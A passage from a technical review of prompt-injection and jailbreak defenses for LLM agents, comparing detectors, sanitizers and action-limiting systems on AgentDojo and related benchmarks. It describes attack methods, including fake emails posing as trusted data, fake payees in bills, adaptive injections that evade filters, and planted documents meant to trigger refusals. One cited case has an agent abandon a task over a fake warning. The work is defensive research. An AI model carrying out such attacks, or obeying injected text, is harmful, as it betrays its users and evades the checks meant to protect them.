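Each task comes with a list of tool calls that solves it, so the benchmark can put the injection in data that the agent has to read. Afterwards, a program checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment, such as the list of bank transfers. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

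This design puts withholding at a disadvantage because the injection usually sits in data that the task needs, and each task counts as either solved or failed. A summary of nine emails out of ten might satisfy a real user but could count as a failure.

### One detector and two firewalls

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared a detector with two "firewalls" placed between an agent and its tools. Each firewall is an ordinary language model with a short prompt and no extra training:

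- The *minimizer* checks what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private information that the tool doesn't need.
- The *sanitizer* reads each tool result together with the user's request and rewrites the result without any instructions unrelated to that request.

The detector was the ProtectAI classifier, which often reacts to single words such as "ignore", as Li and Liu found. AgentDojo's original version stops the agent whenever the detector flags something, but Bhagwatkar and colleagues do not say whether their version did the same or only dropped the flagged result. *Passing the Test You Trained On* counts the task as blocked either way, because the agent loses data it asked for.

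The table gives the results for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, averaged over the four environments. The attack tells the agent which tool to use for the attacker's goal. The "repeated request" defense repeats the user's request after each tool result. The "corrected" column comes from a version of AgentDojo in which Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed the flaws described below.

| Defense | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Utility under attack, corrected | ASR |
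|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 60.9% | 72.2% | 34.2% |
| Detector | 40.5% | 32.0% | 39.7% | 14.0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 54.9% | 64.0% | 13.4% |
| Sanitizer | 67.7% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 0.0% |
| Minimizer + sanitizer | 58.4% | 60.5% | 66.5% | 0.2% |
| Repeated request | 81.5% | 69.9% | 79.9% | 23.7% |

The sanitizer did better than the detector on every measure. It stopped almost every attack, and with it the agent finished about 68% of tasks whether or not there was an injection. The detector let 14% of attacks succeed and made the agent fail about half of the clean tasks it would otherwise have finished.

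The minimizer helps when an attacker wants to steal data, but it sometimes removes or changes information needed for the task. In one case, the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels from earlier search results. The minimizer replaced the hotels with famous ones in Paris and London that it predicted would have high ratings.

If a detector aborts the agent after every flag, catching every injection means failing every attacked task. In an AgentDojo test reported in *CommandSans* (2025), a detector stopped every attack on a GPT-4o agent, but the agent finished only 7% of clean tasks and 8% of attacked ones. With a sanitizer, 22% of attacks succeeded, but the agent finished 79% of clean tasks and 54% of attacked ones.

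Blocking can also stop legitimate tasks without preventing much harm. In an offline test in *CT0*, a model made unwanted tool requests in 29 of 165 attacks, and adding a guard reduced this only to 26. Whenever the guard blocked a source, the legitimate task that depended on it became impossible.

### What the sanitizer costs without an attack

The refusing defense relied on a small classifier and the sanitizer on GPT-4o, so these experiments don't isolate the choice between cleaning and refusing. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and never flagged a clean result as an attack. If so, a system could use GPT-4o to flag attacks, withhold those results and pass the others on unchanged. Clean tasks would then lose almost no utility, whereas rewriting every result lowered clean utility by 15 percentage points.

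The loss was largest in the chat service, where clean utility fell from 92% to 60%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the sanitizer. In two, the sanitizer had removed information the agent needed, which is hard to reconcile with a false positive rate of zero. They attribute the other seven to mistakes by the agent, since the necessary information was still there. But the agent made these mistakes less often without the sanitizer, so the rewriting may have contributed to them.

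The size of the loss is also uncertain. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the sanitizer's clean utility as 74% in its main comparison but 68% in its detailed results, and does not explain the difference. On τ-bench, which tests longer conversations between users and agents, the sanitizer raised clean utility from 52% to 59%, while the detector lowered it to 7%.

Sanitizing also takes time. Running AgentDojo's attack-free tasks took 511 seconds without a defense and 1,697 with the sanitizer. *CausalArmor* (2026) criticizes the delay and lost utility caused by sanitizing everything, and instead chooses when and where to sanitize.

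A sanitizer that rewrites text can help an attacker. In one test, a sanitizer flagged an injection written in an unusual encoding of English as suspicious, but decoded it into plain English instead of deleting it. The agent then booked a hotel the user had not asked for. A method that only deletes text cannot fail this way.

The near-zero attack success rate (ASR) in the table holds only when the attack is recognizable. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues disguised injections as routine notes or trusted system information, 12.5% succeeded against the sanitizer in the chat service. Attacks that adapted to the sanitizer's responses raised the total to 30%.

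### Flaws in the benchmark

Some AgentDojo injections overwrite data that the task needs. In one case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the injection has replaced the amount and the account number. The agent cannot pay the bill even if it ignores the attacker, and a sanitizer that removes the injection leaves an empty bill. Bhagwatkar and colleagues restored the missing details and put the injection after them.

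They also changed how the benchmark scores some tasks. In one, the agent has to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The original program checks that Alice has received exactly one new message, so if the attacker also makes the agent send her a link, the user's task counts as failed. The corrected program counts the task as done if one of the messages contains the summary.

Whether this strict check was a flaw depends on how utility under attack should be defined. Debenedetti and colleagues defined it as completing the user's task without side effects from the attack, so by their definition an agent that sent a second message should fail. In the corrected version, an agent can get full credit for the user's task while also carrying out the attacker's. In the example with the restored bill, the agent sent the attacker a small payment before paying the bill.

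The corrections raised utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% without a defense, but only from 68.0% to 72.6% with the sanitizer. This cut the sanitizer's lead from 7.1 percentage points to 0.4. Its main benefit is preventing the attacker's action, since the attack success rate without a defense stayed at 34%.

The corrections also affect how common attacks must be before the sanitizer increases the total number of finished tasks. Let $U_0$ and $U_a$ be the agent's clean utility and utility under attack without a defense, and let $S_0$ and $S_a$ be the same figures with the sanitizer. The sanitizer increases the total if the share of tasks with an injection is above

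$$p^* = \frac{U_0 - S_0}{(U_0 - U_a) + (S_a - S_0)}$$

$p^*$ is 68% with the original figures, 97% with the corrected ones, and 32% with those from the main comparison, which used a different attack. Few users face injections that often, so an always-on sanitizer like this one will usually reduce the number of finished tasks. The sanitizer can still be worthwhile if a successful attack would empty a bank account.

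Other benchmarks have worse problems. Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tool to each step of the agent's plan, even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defense fell from about 68% to 9%. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a detector that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

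Later researchers have added checks against the overwriting problem. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) inserts text into AgentDojo but protects fields that identify people or places, such as the name of a chat channel. It also records whether the agent saw the inserted text, because an agent that never reads an injection hasn't resisted it.

### Attacks with no instruction to remove

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that use false data instead of instructions and disguise it as information from a trusted source.

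Suppose the caterer's email contains text formatted like a second email, with the user's manager as the sender and a new number of guests for Friday. The email program treats this text as part of the caterer's email, but the model may read it as a separate email from the manager. If it does, it carries out the user's request with false information, even though the email contains no instruction to do anything else.

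Choi and colleagues describe the difference formally. Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and the user, $D_T$ the trusted data (such as a sender's address), $D_U$ the untrusted data (such as the body of an email) and $D_A$ the attacker's text. The symbol $\Vert$ means that one text contains or is joined to the other. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

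$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In a data injection, it behaves as if that text were part of the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U))$$

On an AgentDojo agent using GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4o, only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections succeeded without an added defense, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. The detector Prompt Guard 2 flagged 35% of the ordinary injections but none of the data injections, so withholding flagged documents would not have stopped the data injections. For a model this resistant to ordinary injections, a defense that targets only those can prevent few successful attacks, but it may still make the agent fail tasks that contain no injection.

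These attacks rely on delimiters, characters such as quotation marks and brackets that mark where one piece of data ends and another begins. A sanitizer can delete delimiters from untrusted text, but it has to delete many different characters because the attack also works with ones that a normal program would not accept as delimiters. Some of these characters also appear in web addresses and file paths, which the agent may need.

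Choi and colleagues measured the damage by asking models questions about web pages and about JSON data such as emails and calendars. They also tested a different defense, which adds a random code to each field name or web page element so that an attacker cannot easily imitate it. The table shows GPT-5.2's results when the attacker does not try to guess the code.

| Defense | JSON, correct without attack | JSON, ASR | Web pages, correct without attack | Web pages, ASR |
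|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 41.8% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Deleting delimiters | 67.9% | 3.0% | 68.3% | 8.3% |
| Random codes | 83.9% | 3.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

Deleting delimiters stopped most attacks but made the model answer nearly a third of ordinary questions incorrectly. Random codes stopped about as many attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. But in the full agent test, random codes reduced the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. They don't help much when an attacker adds a false entry to a list, such as a fake transaction, and the agent adds up the whole list without checking the codes.

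This is strong evidence against deleting characters, but weaker evidence against sanitizers that use a language model, because Choi and colleagues did not test any. Such a sanitizer could misread the false email just as the agent does. DataFilter might have an advantage because it cleans each field separately and would receive the supposed email from the manager as part of the caterer's message. But it was trained to remove instructions, and the false email doesn't need to contain any.

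Other defenses check the agent's actions instead of the text. The strictest defense that Choi and colleagues tested tracks where data comes from and limits what the agent can do with untrusted data. It stopped every data injection, but clean utility fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. *SPILLWAY* (2026) more narrowly checks an action's target, such as the recipient of a payment. A recipient that appears in a tool result but not in the user's request must come from a suitable field of a read-only tool or fall under a fixed rule. With this check, AgentDojo's standard injection never redirected an action to the attacker's target.

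### When simple patterns beat trained filters

A sanitizer doesn't always need a language model. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) tested three sanitizers on models that generate training data by writing questions and answers about documents. They put an instruction, such as an order to reply only with a fixed phrase, in the middle of each passage and measured how often the models followed it in their answers. The tests covered 17 types of instruction and six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

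| Sanitizer | Answers that followed the injection | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 100% |
| Keywords and text patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |

The simplest method deleted any sentence or paragraph that matched a list of suspicious words and patterns. It stopped more injections than either learned method and removed almost no clean text.

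But Alimaskina and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks and did not test attackers who changed their wording in response to the filter. Many of the attacks used direct commands that a list of patterns can easily catch, and an attacker who knows or guesses the list can choose other words. Even in this test, the patterns often missed instructions formatted as a list of frequently asked questions, because some of the lines contained none of the suspicious words.

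The documents were also research papers and medical records, which rarely contain instructions to the reader, so the same patterns could remove much more legitimate text from the emails and bills an agent reads. The test therefore supports simple patterns as an easy way to remove known attacks from research papers and medical records, but not as a replacement for other defenses.

### Which tasks favor cleaning, and which favor withholding?

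Cleaning is best when the user needs the rest of a particular document and a small error would do little harm. If an assistant summarizes a long report, deleting one suspicious sentence usually preserves most of the report's value. Documents that contain legitimate requests, like the caterer's email, are harder to clean safely.

Withholding is better when the task has many interchangeable sources. An assistant that compares hotels can drop one suspicious review out of 50 with little loss.

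Withholding is also safer when the attacker may have written the whole document and the agent is about to do something hard to undo. If an invoice contains a planted instruction, a sanitizer can delete it but cannot verify the account number. The agent should withhold the invoice and ask the user to confirm the payment details. The same applies to a software fix from a stranger, because the code may be malicious even after a sanitizer has removed every suspicious sentence.

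Stopping the whole task is rarely the best response to one bad document. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), an agent told to be cautious stopped reviewing software metrics because a document contained a fake compliance warning. When the document had a label showing where its text came from, the agent checked the warning against official records and finished the review.

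## Does either strategy hold against an attacker who adapts?

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defense, either by studying how the defense works or by watching which attempts succeed. The sanitizers and detectors that researchers have tested become much less effective against such attackers, while limits on what an agent may do have held up better. Researchers have also proved that, for image classifiers, rejecting attacks and cleaning them are nearly the same problem.

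### Perfect rejection would make cleaning possible

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is about as hard as classifying it correctly if computing time doesn't matter. Many researchers had assumed that detection was easier.

Suppose a classifier $f$ either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust around a clean image $x$ up to distance ε if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of $x$. The distance $d$ can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

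An attacker changes $x$ by at most ε/2 and submits the result, $\hat{x}$. The system never sees $x$, but it can recover the right label:

1. Run $f$ on $\hat{x}$. If $f$ accepts it, return the label.
2. If $f$ rejects it, search within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for any image that $f$ accepts, and return that image's label.

The search always finds something, because $x$ lies within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts $x$. If the search returns some other image $x'$, then

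$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Since $f$ never gives a wrong label within ε of $x$, and it accepted $x'$, its label for $x'$ is correct. The same reasoning applies to step 1.

This search is a sanitizer because it replaces a suspicious image with a nearby one that passes the check. A perfect detector for changes of size ε would therefore give a perfect sanitizer for changes of size ε/2. The sanitizer would be extremely slow, since with a neural network the search is an intractable optimization problem.

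Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr used the proof to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed detection rates implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built. One detector's claimed rate implied 75% accuracy on altered images, while the best classifier reached 30% on images altered by the same amount. Researchers had tested most of the 14 only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

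### Why the proof does not carry over to text

The proof applies only if the attacker makes a small change to a clean input and there is a suitable way to measure the size of that change. Someone who controls a web page can write as much as they like on it, so the attacked text may be very different from a clean version. A jailbreak may have no clean version at all. Tramèr points out that the proof does not directly cover even stickers placed on an image, because the usual measure of a sticker's size violates the triangle inequality.

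A small change to a text can also change the right response. If an attacker alters one digit of an account number, the nearest text that a detector accepts may still contain the wrong number.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who can submit any input, which Tramèr's proof does not cover, and prove a different result for classification. If the stronger side has roughly the square of the weaker side's computing power, then either a single attack fools every weaker defender, or a single defense withstands every weaker attacker. Part of their proof relies on flagging an input when two classifiers disagree about its label. This works because each input has only one correct label, so at least one of the classifiers must be wrong. But two models can write different summaries of the same email that are both correct,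 so a disagreement between them does not show that either is wrong.

For tasks with many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct an example in which neither alternative exists when the stronger side's advantage is slightly smaller. A defender can still succeed by doing extra computation after seeing each input, as many sanitizers do, but the example is an artificial task built from cryptography. They also cite a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues of image defenses that do extra work on each input. Under adaptive attack, none of these defenses improved on a fixed classifier, and all required more computation.

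### Six rounds of feedback

*AutoDojo* tests language-model agents against an attacker with little information. The attacker can inject text into something the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, but cannot see the agent, its defense or the user's request. The attacker learns only how often the injection works, for example by counting the redirected payments that arrive. Because users make different requests, each injection has to work for as many requests as possible.

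The attacker starts with known injections and improves on them for six rounds. In each round, a language model reviews which attempts have worked, guesses what kind of defense is active and writes one new injection. The main tests used AgentDojo's bank, chat service and travel agency, with 57 user tasks and 389 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal.

Three of the ten defenses, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI, are classifiers that usually serve as detectors. *AutoDojo* used them as sanitizers, running them on each sentence of a tool result and deleting only the sentences they flagged. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attack is one of AgentDojo's standard injections.

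| Defense | What it does | Clean utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | Adds a warning to each tool result | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks where untrusted text begins and ends | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Deletes flagged sentences | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | Deletes flagged sentences | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
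| ProtectAI | Deletes flagged sentences | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Copies out the text without injected instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to a policy based on the user's request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Checks tool calls against a plan made in advance | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and tracks where data comes from | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
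| ROPE | Blocks sensitive tool inputs that come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed injection, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. It also made the agent fail about a third of the clean tasks it would otherwise have completed. DataFilter caused only one additional failure among the agent's 57 tasks, but adapting the attack raised its success rate (ASR) from 12.6% to 33.4%.

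In some rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. *AutoDojo* counts only newly written injections, even if an old one works better. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two success rates is a better guide to the risk.

Results on newer models show that a fixed test can greatly overstate how well a sanitizer works. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, DataFilter cut the fixed attack's success rate from 22.6% to 2.3%, but it cut the adaptive attack's only from 16.5% to 14.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all attacks without a defense, and only 1.8% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Adding PIGuard reduced this to 0.8% but lowered clean utility from 70.2% to 47.4%.

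Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack achieved most of its success early, with a success rate of 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. Giving the attacker more information, including PIGuard's scores, lowered the rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model writing the injections wrote them mainly to get past PIGuard, and they became less effective at steering the agent. This partly supports the dilemma that Geng and colleagues describe, in which an injection that is harder to detect also has less influence, but an attacker can still succeed often despite this trade-off.

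The choice of adaptive attack also matters. With the same budget, none of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded more than 5.7% of the time against DataFilter. A developer who had tested only those four would have thought DataFilter much safer than it is.

### When a document decides what the agent does

*AutoDojo* sorts user requests into three groups by how much they leave to outside text. Some requests specify everything, such as changing an address to a particular street and number. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The third group leaves the action itself to a document, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

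The table gives the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-4o-mini for each group.

| Defense | User specifies everything | Document supplies details | Document chooses the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
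| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

If a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, every item on the list counts as a legitimate instruction. An attacker only has to add an item that looks like the others, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands will find nothing suspicious. DataFilter uses the user's request to identify which instructions belong to the task, but this request covers every item on the list, including the attacker's.

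Something similar can happen when the document supplies only the details. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the fixed injection, which openly gave the agent orders. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard left it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker. The file contained no genuine payment details, so the agent could not have completed the task even with a perfect sanitizer.

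The last column of the table comes from only 24 cases across four user tasks, so its exact figures are uncertain. But *AutoDojo* found the same pattern in two of three environments in AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. In the third, a simulated everyday assistant, the agent read about the same amount of injected text regardless of what the user had asked, and the three groups had similar success rates.

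### Limiting what the agent can do

The last four defenses in the first table restrict the agent's actions. They don't need to recognize an injection, so an attacker can't get around a correct rule by rewording the injection alone.

CaMeL is the strictest of them. One model writes a program using only the user's request. Another model extracts information from emails and web pages but cannot call tools. Before each tool call, the software checks where every input came from and whether the rules allow that source. If a user asks for a summary of ten emails, for example, the program would contain no step that sends money, so even a persuasive instruction in one of the emails to make a payment would have no effect.

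Progent instead derives a list of permitted tool calls from the request and can update it as the agent works. When a user asks for everything on a to-do list, Progent often permits only tools that read data, because the user hasn't named any other action. This restriction explains why these tasks were not especially dangerous with Progent on GPT-4o-mini, but it can prevent the agent from doing what the user wanted.

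ROPE checks sensitive inputs such as the recipient of a payment and normally requires them to come from the user. Under a strict version of this rule, an agent could not pay a genuine bill if the account number appeared only on the bill itself.

These limits can therefore make an agent less useful. CaMeL cut GPT-4o-mini's clean utility from 66.7% to 26.3%, and Choi and colleagues found a similar loss with the strictest defense they tested. Progent and ROPE reduced GPT-4o-mini's clean utility much less. But on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, Progent cut it from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE left it at 43.3%.

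The limits can also fail. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the adaptive attack beat Progent in 5 of the 24 cases where a document determined the action. The attack success rates for Progent and DRIFT may be too low, because both defenses rely on a helper model and the attacker practiced against a cheaper substitute for it. ROPE shares several authors with *AutoDojo*, so a test of ROPE by other researchers would be valuable.

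Developers could retrain a text filter on the new injections, but an attacker could then run the same six rounds against the retrained filter. *AutoDojo* therefore favors rules about where tool inputs may come from. Such rules do little when an answer requires no tool, so they could not stop the caterer's planted sentence from appearing as praise in a summary.

### Replaying a step with weaker text

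He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, combine attribution, sanitizing and refusal. Their system asks whether the user's request or the outside text is responsible for a tool call. It does this each time the agent proposes one:

1. A language model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. It turns structured data into plain sentences and orders into reports. For example, a command to send a report becomes a remark that the text calls for sending it.
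2. The agent repeats the current step with the rewritten text. Its earlier actions stay the same, so the two versions do not drift apart.
3. If the agent proposes an equivalent tool call again, the system carries out the original call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

Let $p(c)$ be the probability of tool call $c$ with the original text and $p_0(c)$ its probability with text that supplies information but no commands. He and colleagues define the text's control effect as

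$$\mathrm{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p_0(c)$$

If weakening the text lowers the probability of a payment from 0.90 to 0.01, the control effect is the natural log of 90, or about 4.5. If the probability falls only to 0.80, the control effect is about 0.1. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether the call appears again instead. If the call reappears with slightly different inputs, another model checks whether it still fits the user's request.

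AttriGuard uses a sanitized text to test an action, while the agent works from the original. In an experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, AttriGuard stopped every attack, and so did letting the agent work only from the sanitized text, but clean utility was 70.6% with AttriGuard and 61.8% with the sanitized text alone. Rewriting the text can lose details the agent needs. When the rewriting only turned structured data into sentences, 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

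Against four fixed attacks on AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the ASR to zero or nearly zero on every model tested. It also raised the average time per task on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 11 seconds to 32, though CaMeL took 165. On Llama-3.3-70B, AttriGuard lowered clean utility in the travel environment by about 20 percentage points. Tasks there often need many tool calls, and each call must pass the replay check.

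For the adaptive test, He and colleagues gave the attacker a description of the defense, feedback on its decisions and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. In this test, AttriGuard used a stronger form of rewriting that also weakened the reasons a text gives for an action. They ran the same test on PIGuard, PromptArmor, MELON and MetaSecAlign. MELON repeats a step without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions.

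| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive | Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | Llama-3.3-70B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| PromptArmor | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| MELON | 0.0% | 82.0% | – | – |
| MetaSecAlign | – | – | 1.6% | 24.6% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

AttriGuard failed in only four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successful attacks against AttriGuard, but it raised the attack success rate against MELON to 90.2%. Some attacks were designed to make the rewriting model leave the injected text unchanged, but these did not get past AttriGuard.

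All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent might reasonably look up more information while doing a user's task, so a mild hint was enough and still worked after the rewriting.

This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from AttriGuard's developers and a small sample. The developers also left out tasks in which the user lets an untrusted document decide the action, where *AutoDojo* found text filters weakest. AttriGuard cannot help much with these tasks, because the user has told the agent to follow the document. It also checks only tool calls, so it would not stop the caterer's praise.

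### Which defenses have other researchers tried to break?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with success rates above 90% for most of them. They used several kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In one set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every one.

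Detectors did badly in these tests. ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor each let through more than 90% of attacks. PIGuard let through 71% when the attacker could see its confidence score. It let through 52% to 56% in the tests by He and colleagues, and 28% on GPT-4o-mini in *AutoDojo*. The tests behind these PIGuard figures used different agents, cases and budgets, so no single figure describes how robust it is. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they stop unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

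None of the 12 defenses deletes or rewrites the input, so these results don't directly show how sanitizers perform. *PISmith* tests two sanitizers, DataFilter and PromptArmor. The paper trains a small language model to write injections, rewarding it for each one that succeeds. Strong defenses block nearly every early attempt, so the training gives extra weight to the rare successes and keeps the attacker's attempts varied.

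The attacker trained on only 100 examples from one set of questions, but it also worked on 12 other sets. No defense in this comparison kept the attack success rate low while preserving the model's usefulness on clean inputs. The defenses that preserved usefulness were easier to break, and the more resistant ones also removed or blocked much harmless text. The protected model had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger model might have resisted more of the attacks.

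The same method worked on GPT-5-nano, which its developer had trained to resist injections. With no added defense, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against this model at most 2% of the time. *PISmith* raised the success rate to 24% per attempt, and to 52% after training on a wider range of tasks.

Outside tests of sanitizers are scarcer for jailbreaks. The study by Nasr and colleagues tested two jailbreak defenses, an added safety prompt and a model trained to resist attacks, neither of which is a sanitizer. Among systems that refuse, Anthropic's classifiers have been tested by people trying to break them, but Anthropic organized those tests itself. The main evidence on soft removal is the developers' own test of Token Highlighter, in which adapting the GCG attack to the defense raised the attack's success rate on Vicuna by about ten percentage points.

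Several sanitizers with very low reported attack success rates were not tested in any of these adaptive studies by other researchers. They include PISanitizer, Rennervate, SONAR and PromptLocate for injections, and Semantic Smoothing and the suffix filter for jailbreaks. *PISmith* shares authors with PISanitizer and cites it but does not test it. PISanitizer's near-zero rates deserve caution until such a study tests it, because PromptArmor also stopped every fixed attack on the 61 cases that He and colleagues chose for their adaptive test, yet adaptive attacks beat it in 30% to 41% of those cases.

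## When should a system clean an input, refuse it, or do both?

A system can clean some inputs and refuse others. Jain and colleagues recommend paraphrasing only flagged prompts, which does less harm than refusing them when the flags are false alarms. By their figures, refusing every ordinary instruction that their windowed perplexity filter flags would lose about 8.9% of the value of ordinary use. Paraphrasing those instructions would lose only about 0.9%, because it makes answers about 10% worse.

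Paraphrasing lets through some attacks that a refusal would stop. Whether to paraphrase or refuse depends on how likely a flagged input is to be an attack and how much damage the attack could do.

### A cost rule for flagged inputs

Suppose a detector has flagged an input. Let

- $p$ be the chance that the input is an attack,
- $s$ the chance that the attack still succeeds after cleaning,
- $L$ the damage if it succeeds,
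- $V$ the value of the user's task, and
- $u$ the share of that value that cleaning destroys.

Refusing prevents the damage but delivers nothing, so its score is zero. Cleaning risks an expected damage of $psL$. If the threat is a jailbreak, cleaning is useful only when the flag is a false alarm, because an attacker has no legitimate task. The system should therefore clean if

$$psL < (1-p)(1-u)V$$

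If the threat is an indirect injection, the user has a legitimate task either way, and the system should clean if

$$psL < (1-u)V$$

The numbers in this example and in the table are made up. Let $V$ be 1, $s$ and $u$ both be 0.1, and $L$ be 20, so that a successful attack does 20 times as much damage as the task is worth. The system should then clean a possible jailbreak if $p$ is below 0.31 and a possible injection if $p$ is below 0.45. The table shows how these cut-offs change with the damage.

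| Damage ($L$) | Clean a possible jailbreak if $p$ is below | Clean a possible injection if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | Any value |
| 20 | 31% | 45% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The difference between jailbreaks and injections disappears when the damage is very large, because the cut-off is then so low that almost every input near it is a false alarm. Cleaning a false alarm has the same value for both types of attack.

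Because attacks are rare, $p$ can be low even with a good detector; it was only 8% in the earlier example of a service receiving 100,000 inputs. With $s$ and $u$ at 0.1, cleaning is better in that example unless an attack does about 100 times as much damage as a task is worth. A rude answer from a homework assistant would do less damage than that, but help with a chemical weapon would do far more, which supports Anthropic's decision to have its classifiers refuse such requests.

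The cut-offs also depend on how well cleaning works. With $u$ still at 0.1 and $L$ at 20, GCG's success rates after paraphrasing put the jailbreak cut-off at 47% for Vicuna ($s$ = 0.05) but only 5% for Alpaca ($s$ = 0.88). On GPT-4o-mini, DataFilter let through 12.6% of fixed injections and 33.4% of adaptive ones, so adaptive attacks would lower the injection cut-off from 36% to 13%. A developer who sets the cut-off using fixed attacks will therefore clean inputs that the system should refuse.

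Paraphrasing can fail in the same way. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and optimized a prompt that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an attack string. They had full access to the paraphraser, and they expect the attack to be harder without that access.

When the system withholds a single document, $V$ is only the value the document adds to the task. If one hotel review out of 50 contributes 2% of the value, the injection cut-off at $L = 20$ falls from 45% to 0.9%, so the system should usually drop the review.

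When $p$ is very low, leaving the input alone may be best. If half of all injections would succeed without cleaning, cleaning prevents expected damage of $p(0.5 - 0.1)L$ but causes a loss of $uV$. At $L = 20$, cleaning is worthwhile only if $p$ is above about 1.3%.

The rule doesn't cover attacks that the detector misses. When Jain and colleagues optimized ten-token GCG strings to look less unusual, the strings still jailbroke the models 52% of the time, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. A system that cleans only flagged prompts would send those 32% to the model unchanged.

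### Attackers who want a refusal

The rule assumes that an attacker gains nothing from a refusal, but some attackers want to stop a service from working. For example, a company might want a search assistant to stop answering questions about a competitor's product.

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on systems that retrieve five documents to answer a question. For each question, they planted one document that made answering seem dangerous, discriminatory or illegal. The planted documents contained no instructions, and the researchers prepared them using other models, without feedback from the target system.

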